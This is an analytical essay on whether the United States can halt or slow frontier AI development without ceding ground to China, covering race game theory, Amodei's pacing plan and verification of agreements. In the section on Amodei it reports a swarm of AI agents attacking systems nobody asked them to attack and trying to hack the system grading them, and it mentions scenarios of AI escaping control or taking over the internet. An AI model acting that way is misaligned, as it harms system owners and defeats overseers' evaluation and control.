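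### Where being first still matters

The Harvard economist Jason Furman took a position between the two camps in a September 2026 interview, saying that the race has no finish line and that being first will matter in only a few areas (*Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet, 2026). He compared frontier companies to carmakers raising their cars' top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers would care, but a car that does 100 is fast enough for almost everyone else.

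Furman also sees little in the AI business of what made Google and Facebook so dominant. People had to be on Facebook because their friends were, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a friend prefers Claude, and switching is fairly easy. He considers it far from certain that the winner will take most of the market, although investors value AI companies as if it will. The prices of Chinese models support his doubt. According to Graylin, those released around Lunar New Year 2026 performed within a few percent of the leading American models and cost about a tenth as much to use.

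Furman thinks the best model does matter in some areas, including cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research. He adds that the country with the leading companies gains from their stock market value. These exceptions are large, because supporters of the winner-take-all claim mostly expect a country to dominate the world through hacking, weapons and research, not by selling chatbots. Furman agrees that in security matters the second-best model may not be good enough. His comparison with cars also leaves out that a better model may help engineers design the next one, which a faster car does not.

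Graylin argues that even a lead in hacking is brief. Soon after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to all users, performed about as well on new cybersecurity benchmarks. But both companies are American, so one catching up with the other is weak evidence of how quickly a country can lose its lead.

### Who promotes the race

Katja Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when racing is not in their interest. She imagines chess champions at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and notes that playing hard does not make it a chess tournament. She also compares AI developers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that an enemy will get its prize first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling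 is a poor reason to pull. But a city confident of finding treasure would have good reason to hurry, so whether the comparison holds depends on how likely developers are to control what they build.

Many of the people who say America must race have something to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes years of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI, a company with large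 defence contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI war".

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan, according to Transformer, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Google described a "global AI competition" in its submission and, as Abiri notes, also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

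Companies also disagree about which policy a government should choose if it wants to win the race. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips widely, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, whereas Anthropic wants tighter export controls.

A claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere and have legitimate concerns. The opposite claim, that no country can keep AI to itself, benefits Nvidia because it weakens the case for stopping the company from selling chips to China. Outsiders can often check what companies say about China, and whether a lead in AI compounds depends on how AI research works.

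Arbel and Tokson worry that the idea of a race could be self-fulfilling. Each government's spending looks like a threat to the other, which responds by spending more, and both end up less secure. If that is already happening, the United States and China may now be in a real race, even if companies exaggerated it at first. But a real race could still give neither country a lasting advantage.

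## The case that development continues whatever one country decides

AI development could go on after one country stopped even if no country could ever win outright. The argument for this has four premises:

1. At least one other state has the ability to build frontier AI.
2. Its government has a motive to continue.
3. Its law permits the work, or the government can change the law.
4. The country that stops cannot deny it the inputs.

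If all four premises are true of even one state, development continues. A critic therefore has to show that, for every capable state, at least one premise is false. At the frontier, the critic has to show this only for China, since no other state could realistically carry on without the United States.

China's government has given little sign that it lacks a motive to keep developing AI. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. But they were responding to a proposal while American companies were still working at full speed, so their reactions are weak evidence of what they would do if the United States stopped and they had less reason to fear falling behind.

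The third premise adds little in China, where the party that wants AI development also controls the law. It would matter more if China stopped and the question were whether the United States would continue, because American courts, states and voters can obstruct their government.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If so, the United States can deny China a good part of its scarcest input. China makes some chips and already owns others, so losing access would probably slow its AI development but not end it. A US halt could also make chips easier to get. American companies use most of the world's best AI chips, and if they stopped buying, Nvidia and TSMC would look for customers elsewhere unless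 the law prevented them.

### From Bostrom to "if we don't, China will"

The most general source of the argument is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in an essay on the future of humanity and repeated in *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not stop (EA Forum reference page, *Technological completion conjecture*).

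Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when a capability will arrive or which country will develop it. A capability that arrives in two centuries would satisfy it as well as one that arrives next year, so it can't show that a halt would fail to delay AI. It also requires only that science as a whole continue. If every country banned frontier AI but kept improving chips and mathematics, the conjecture would still imply that superintelligence eventually arrives. This is a reason to doubt that any ban, even a worldwide one, can last forever. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive could matter a great deal.

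How long "eventually" takes depends on how technology in general progresses. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes several possible paths, including steady progress and cycles of acceleration and slowdown, and argues that today's AI debate rests on people's beliefs about which path is likely.

Two rival countries may each have a reason to race whatever the other does. A country that holds back falls behind if its rival races, and misses a chance to get ahead if its rival holds back too. Game theorists call racing the dominant choice in this situation. Both countries therefore race, although both would be better off if both held back. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure, but only if the payoffs meet certain conditions.

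Racing may not be a country's best choice regardless of what its rivals do. A country that expected to lose control of its own AI would gain nothing by racing against a rival that had stopped. Dasdan notes that in some arms races, a state prefers restraint as long as it expects others to show restraint too. He also shows that when the same players face the choice repeatedly, the threat of a return to racing can keep them restrained if they are patient enough and can detect cheating. He still scores AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, though on an index that he devised and calls heuristic.

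Even where racing is the dominant strategy, this supports only the second premise. It explains why a government would want to continue, but the government would also need chips to do so. It is also a poor argument against a joint halt, because both countries would prefer a joint halt to racing.

In politics, the argument becomes "if we don't, China will". Hsiao reports that Trump called the slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down self-sabotage. But China will very probably develop AI even if the United States continues, so American development only affects who gets there first and by how much. Anyone who uses the slogan to justify going ahead at full speed also has to show that a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents that American speed might cause.

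### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei accepts that China would continue developing AI but still wants the United States to go slower, and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

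He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about how a powerful one might go wrong, but that they can learn this from current models. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety research.

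He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
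3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by the amount that American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, neglect safety and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

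To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington for a crackdown on smuggling and much the same export controls as Anthropic had proposed in May, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he had made similar requests in July, when he also asked for mandatory safety tests but opposed a ban on open-weight models.

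At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. These are mostly reasons why a halt would be undesirable. Only the first bears on feasibility, and it assumes that those states would continue. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. So his main objection seems to be to stopping alone.

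Anthropic has made the same argument about companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the September essay, Downes (2026) reports the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

The November essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. To limit its own speed, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

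Waits of 60 to 90 days could use up a seven-month lead over a rival that doesn't slow down. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the lead would be gone by the third or fourth. The actual delays would probably be shorter, since researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

### Replies from several directions

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that thinks of AI this way is unlikely to stop because a rival did. Some cooperation is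 still possible. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he disputes how much a Chinese lead would matter. A country might lead in model quality, robotics, cyber defence or manufacturing, and he wants Amodei to say which lead would let China dominate, how large it would have to be and how long it would last. He also finds a contradiction in the September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that the same systems will obey the government that owns them. The two fears are compatible if nobody yet knows whether developers will keep control, but fear of Chinese domination is a reason to stay ahead, while fear of losing control is a reason to slow everyone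 down.

Bauschard also worries that a very large American lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Aschenbrenner had already noted that China might sabotage American data centres before it lost the race, and Bauschard adds that China might move against Taiwan.

Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the future of AI is not inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation can change where the money is. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also thinks the embedded evaluators would fail without legal force behind them. Supervisors inside banks have influence because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators with a desk at Anthropic and a much smaller salary would eventually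 apply for jobs there.

Karpf makes a good case that the American government could slow American companies and shouldn't rely on them to slow themselves. But his argument is about American companies and law, so it does not weaken the premise that China would continue.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's standard of safety is still far too low, but the two agree on China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to restrain China, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

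Leavy objects to any slowdown and thinks the plan would also hurt American open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. He notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. But China gained that advantage while American companies were working at full speed, so speed alone evidently doesn't prevent it.

### How much a halt would delay

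Even if all four premises are true, development might continue much more slowly than before. A halt that slows development has achieved something, whether or not the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose the follower is 7 months behind, meaning it can do now what the leader could do 7 months ago. The leader then stops, and the follower continues at half the leader's old speed. How long will the follower take to reach the level the leader would have reached in another 12 months?

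The follower has to close its 7-month gap with the leader, then make the 12 months of progress that the leader would have made without the halt. Those 19 months of progress at the leader's speed take the follower 38 months at half that speed (19 ÷ 0.5). The leader would have taken 12 months, so the halt delays that level of AI by 26 months.

All the numbers are assumptions, and the table varies them.

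| Follower's lag at the halt | Follower's speed, compared with the leader's | Months until it passes the stopped leader | Months until it reaches the target level | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | the same | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| 7 months | half | 14 | 38 | 26 |
| 7 months | a quarter | 28 | 76 | 64 |
| 3.5 months | half | 7 | 31 | 19 |
| 14 months | half | 28 | 52 | 40 |

The follower's speed matters most. Doubling the follower's lag adds 14 months to the 26-month delay, while halving its speed adds 38. The halt would cause no delay only if the follower moved at about 1.6 times the leader's old speed (19 ÷ 12). The calculation does not assume steady progress. If the follower takes twice as long as the leader over every step, it needs 38 months even if AI research is accelerating and each step takes less time than the last.

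China's present speed is a poor guide to how fast it would move after an American halt. It would no longer have new American models and results to learn from. Amodei writes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader who stopped would slow the others down. But American researchers, investors and unsold chips might move abroad. The closest evidence is what happened when single countries restricted other technologies.

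A delay of 26 months is longer than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But he assumed that careful companies at the frontier would use the time. In the example, the follower passes the stopped leader after 14 months and builds everything beyond that point under its own safety rules. Safety research in the country that stopped would help only if the follower adopted it. Even if they agreed on every number in the table, someone who mainly wants time to negotiate might accept losing the lead in exchange for the delay, while someone who mainly fears Chinese power would refuse.

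Under the same assumptions, how much the leader can slow down depends on the follower's speed. If the follower moves as fast as the leader, a total delay of 7 months uses up the leader's lead. If the follower moves at half speed, the leader can also drop to half speed indefinitely and keep its lead. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on export controls, his main way of keeping the follower slow. These controls are also what his Chinese critics resent most, and he needs China's agreement for the third step.

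## The case that states can stop or slow AI in their own interest

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would last only if each government expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Critics of a moratorium assume that both would expect to gain more by breaking it. Several researchers have examined that assumption using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and concluded that racing is not always a country's best choice. The best choice depends on what leaders believe about the prize for winning, the danger of losing control of AI, and their rival's plans.

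Most of these arguments are for both countries holding back together. Astral Codex Ten notes that almost nobody who campaigns for a pause wants one country to stop alone. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China also signs. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, proposes a series of conditional promises, first between company leaders, then between the United States and China, then worldwide. At least one company leader, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

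### From cutting corners to a problem of trust

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model that later researchers start from in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

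If no team knows how skilled anyone is, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. The risk is zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If the two teams halve their enmity, their risk falls to zero.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's skill. For the two hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

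In this model, losing at full enmity is exactly as bad as a disaster. The model therefore excludes players who think a disaster would be worse than the worst defeat, which may make racing look more reasonable than it is.

Supporters of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, a race is extremely dangerous for everyone in it. Rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a nuclear power would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites their argument and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn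 into a war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which a country does better by racing only if its rival races, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better by racing whatever its rival does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. But the numbers are only illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be greater than one in two.

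They also show how sensible leaders could end up racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to 5% would make holding back the safer choice.

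Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reduced the problem to a single comparison. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each of two countries develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

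(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, that gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Leaders who estimate the danger at 1 will accelerate whatever their rival does. Leaders who estimate it at 2 will hold back as long as they expect their rival to do the same.

But if the rival accelerates, the other country should always accelerate too, however great the danger. It will suffer the full loss c either way, and accelerating improves its chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that cooperation would need a reliable way to verify what each side is doing. They also consider a game that repeats until someone builds AGI. Cooperation becomes easier in that game if leaders expect AGI to take a long time and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime.

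### Roussel's four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that a country that fears catastrophe enough should pause even if its rival is racing.

In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence. The result depends on five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning how far the front-runner is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the countries are level.
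- W is the winner's advantage. At 0, a country that loses safely is as well off as the winner. At 1, the winner takes all.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries pay it, and it can be greater than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the capability gap decides who wins.
- s is the probability that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers.

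In their formulas one country always builds superintelligence, so σ measures how much luck there is in the race, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The expected payoff for country i against country j is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Country i gets 1 if it wins and keeps control, 1 − W if its rival wins and keeps control, and −C if the winner loses control.

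If both countries make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x. If only one races, it gains 0.15 in effective capability, because it puts the effort it saves on safety into speed.

For each country there are two thresholds for C. Let L be its chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, the country should pause too once

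C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause once

C > sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, and race otherwise. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses, but the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races.

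### The thresholds worked through

Suppose two countries are evenly matched, with σ = 0.2, and the winner takes all (W = 1). If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 68% of the time.

Suppose the rival pauses, and that a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. A country that also pauses wins half the time, always safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If it races, it wins 68% of the time, but each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is better when C is above about 0.76.

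If the rival races and the country does too, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins, and the country's payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. If the country pauses while the rival races, it still wins 32% of the time, with no risk of catastrophe when it does, so its payoff is about 0.321 − 0.102C. Pausing is better once C is above about 2.16.

The thresholds move a long way when W or σ changes.

| Evenly matched countries | Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival | Pausing is the best reply to a racing rival |
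|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
| W = 0.5, σ = 0.2 | C above −0.12 | C above 0.58 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |

With half as much luck, a country that races alone wins 82% of the time, which makes racing much more tempting. METR's measurements and other evidence about how steadily AI improves are therefore relevant, because a small boost in speed seems to be worth more when progress looks more predictable.

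The United States and China are not evenly matched, though. If one country has a lead of Δ = 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2 as before, it wins 73% of the time when both make the same choice.

| Outcome | Level countries | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 0.76 | C below 0.70 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust (Trust) | C from 0.76 to 2.16 | never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races (Subversion) | never | C from 0.70 to 1.57 |
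| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | C above 2.16 | C above 1.57 |

In the Subversion world, the United States should pause even though China would continue, as people who say "if we don't, China will" predict. The United States is so afraid of catastrophe, and so far ahead, that it prefers a smaller chance of winning safely to a larger chance of winning dangerously. Its lead also makes it easier for both countries to pause without trusting each other, because above 1.57 the leader pauses anyway and the follower is too afraid to take advantage of the pause.

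### How belief in winner-take-all creates the race

When W falls from 1 to 0.5, evenly matched countries don't have to race as long as C is above zero. If C is 0.5, leaders who think the winner takes all will race whatever the other side does, but leaders who think the loser keeps half the value can agree to pause, even though both groups see the catastrophe as equally bad.

The incentive to pause grows with the ratio of how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing to how much better winning would be than losing. For evenly matched countries with σ = 0.2, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses if this ratio is above 0.76, and to a rival that races if it is above 2.16. These thresholds are the same for every value of W above zero. A leader who thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction has a ratio of zero and always races, while one who thinks they would still run a rich,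 independent country after losing has a high ratio and a strong reason to pause.

The belief that the winner takes all could produce a race even if it were false. Evidence that AI spreads quickly between countries could weaken that belief and make an agreement easier to reach.

But people who doubt that superintelligence could conquer the world often also doubt that it could destroy the world. If someone halves their estimates of both the prize for winning and the harm from a catastrophe, each measured relative to losing, the ratio between the two stays the same. The case for pausing is strongest for people who think AI is very dangerous but expect a country that loses the race to do fairly well if there is no catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman argue instead that anyone who believes in the prize should believe in the danger, since only an extremely powerful system could produce either.

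### Which assumptions favour the conclusion

In Roussel's model, a country that pauses still beats an equal rival 32% of the time. In an example where one country is ahead, the leader wins 56% of the time even if it pauses while its rival races. These odds might be realistic for a pause of a few weeks, but a country that truly stopped would eventually lose to any rival that continued.

This assumption strongly favours pausing. If a racing country always beat a pausing one and nothing else in the model changed, racing would be the best reply to a racing rival at any value of C, as in the RAND model. Safe Harmony would disappear for evenly matched countries. They could still agree to pause together, but when W = 1 this would require C to be above 2.33 instead of 0.76.

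Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause works perfectly. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk. They call the pause a moratorium, but it is closer to a slowdown long enough to solve every safety problem. Amodei hopes pacing will help solve such problems. If some danger remained after a pause, pausing would be worth less.

The game ends as soon as one country succeeds. In reality the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own, even if the winner was careful. Ignoring that danger makes the case for pausing look stronger. But a loser that can carry on has not lost everything, so W should be lower, and lowering W would also strengthen the case for pausing. Ending the game at the first success is most reasonable when W = 1, because a winner with total dominance could stop its rival's project. It is less reasonable when W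 = 0.5, where the thresholds are lowest.

Having only two players probably also favours the conclusion that states can stop or slow AI in their own interest. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, and Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger. This limitation matters less today because only the United States and China have realistic access to everything needed to develop frontier AI. It could matter more if chips became cheaper or more countries learned to make them.

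C is whatever leaders believe it is, which by itself doesn't favour either side. But the model gives both countries the same C, and real leaders may disagree about it. If only one president feared catastrophe, that president might pause while the other raced.

Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This affiliation matters more for their claim that fear of AI is rising than for their algebra, which anyone can check.

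### Whether leaders are afraid enough

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks that November, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, cites a more recent sign of concern, a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

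This is good evidence about researchers and the American public, but weak evidence about the two presidents. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may fear loss of control more than Trump does, but he also leads the country that is behind, which has less to lose from a slowdown that binds both.

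### What governments and campaigners have tried

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

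The statement has no legal force. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which objected in reply that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

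*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence very broadly. The definition includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might cover models already on sale. The ban and pause would start in the United States without waiting for China. If China carried on, the United States would be pausing while China raced, the case in which Roussel's thresholds are highest. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

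Diplomats have pursued more modest goals. When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

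Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after the summit, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither step limits how fast a country develops AI. The summit also took place amid fresh American curbs on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

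Even so, an alert channel could help keep a leader from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack and retaliating. Regular contact could build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need. The channel might also raise C, since each serious incident one government reported would give the other a reason to worry about its own systems.

Two wider efforts followed in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing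 AI risks with independent oversight, but this is still only an appeal.

### How countries could check an agreement

In the Trust world, each country pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will, and the confidence it needs depends on C. For evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, leaders who put C at 1 should pause if they are at least about 70% sure that their rival will. At 1.5 they need to be about 30% sure, and at 2 only about 6%. Leaders who fear catastrophe more can therefore pause with less reliable inspections.

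An agreement could be easier to check because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they left a few factories and then trace them to data centres. Katzke and Futerman add that satellites can detect very large data centres, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and functions built into the chips could provide further evidence.

Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose other military secrets. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals who learn they are nearly level may also take fewer safety precautions. It would be safer for inspectors to report whether a country is keeping the agreement but not how good its models are.

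Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI, and that the project would not yet be part of the economy. This looks doubtful now that companies sell their frontier models to businesses and use the same models to build the next ones. Inspectors could probably spot a giant new training run, but AI agents doing research in an ordinary data centre would be much harder to detect.

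Counting chips also works only while few companies make them. China already makes some of its own, and American export controls give it a strong reason to make more. The controls slow China down now, but they could eventually leave it with a separate supply of chips that foreign inspectors would find harder to count.

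## How far behind the followers are, and whether the gap is growing

Published estimates put China's best AI models two to nine months behind America's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), also from Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model released that April. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, give figures without explaining how they were measured. Parekh relays a report by The Information on what researchers at DeepSeek thought in October 2026.

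| Source | Period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months |
| CAISI, using its own tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's published results | April 2026 | The same models | 2 months |
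| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Frontier models | 2 to 3 months |
| DeepSeek researchers | October 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 3 to 6 months |
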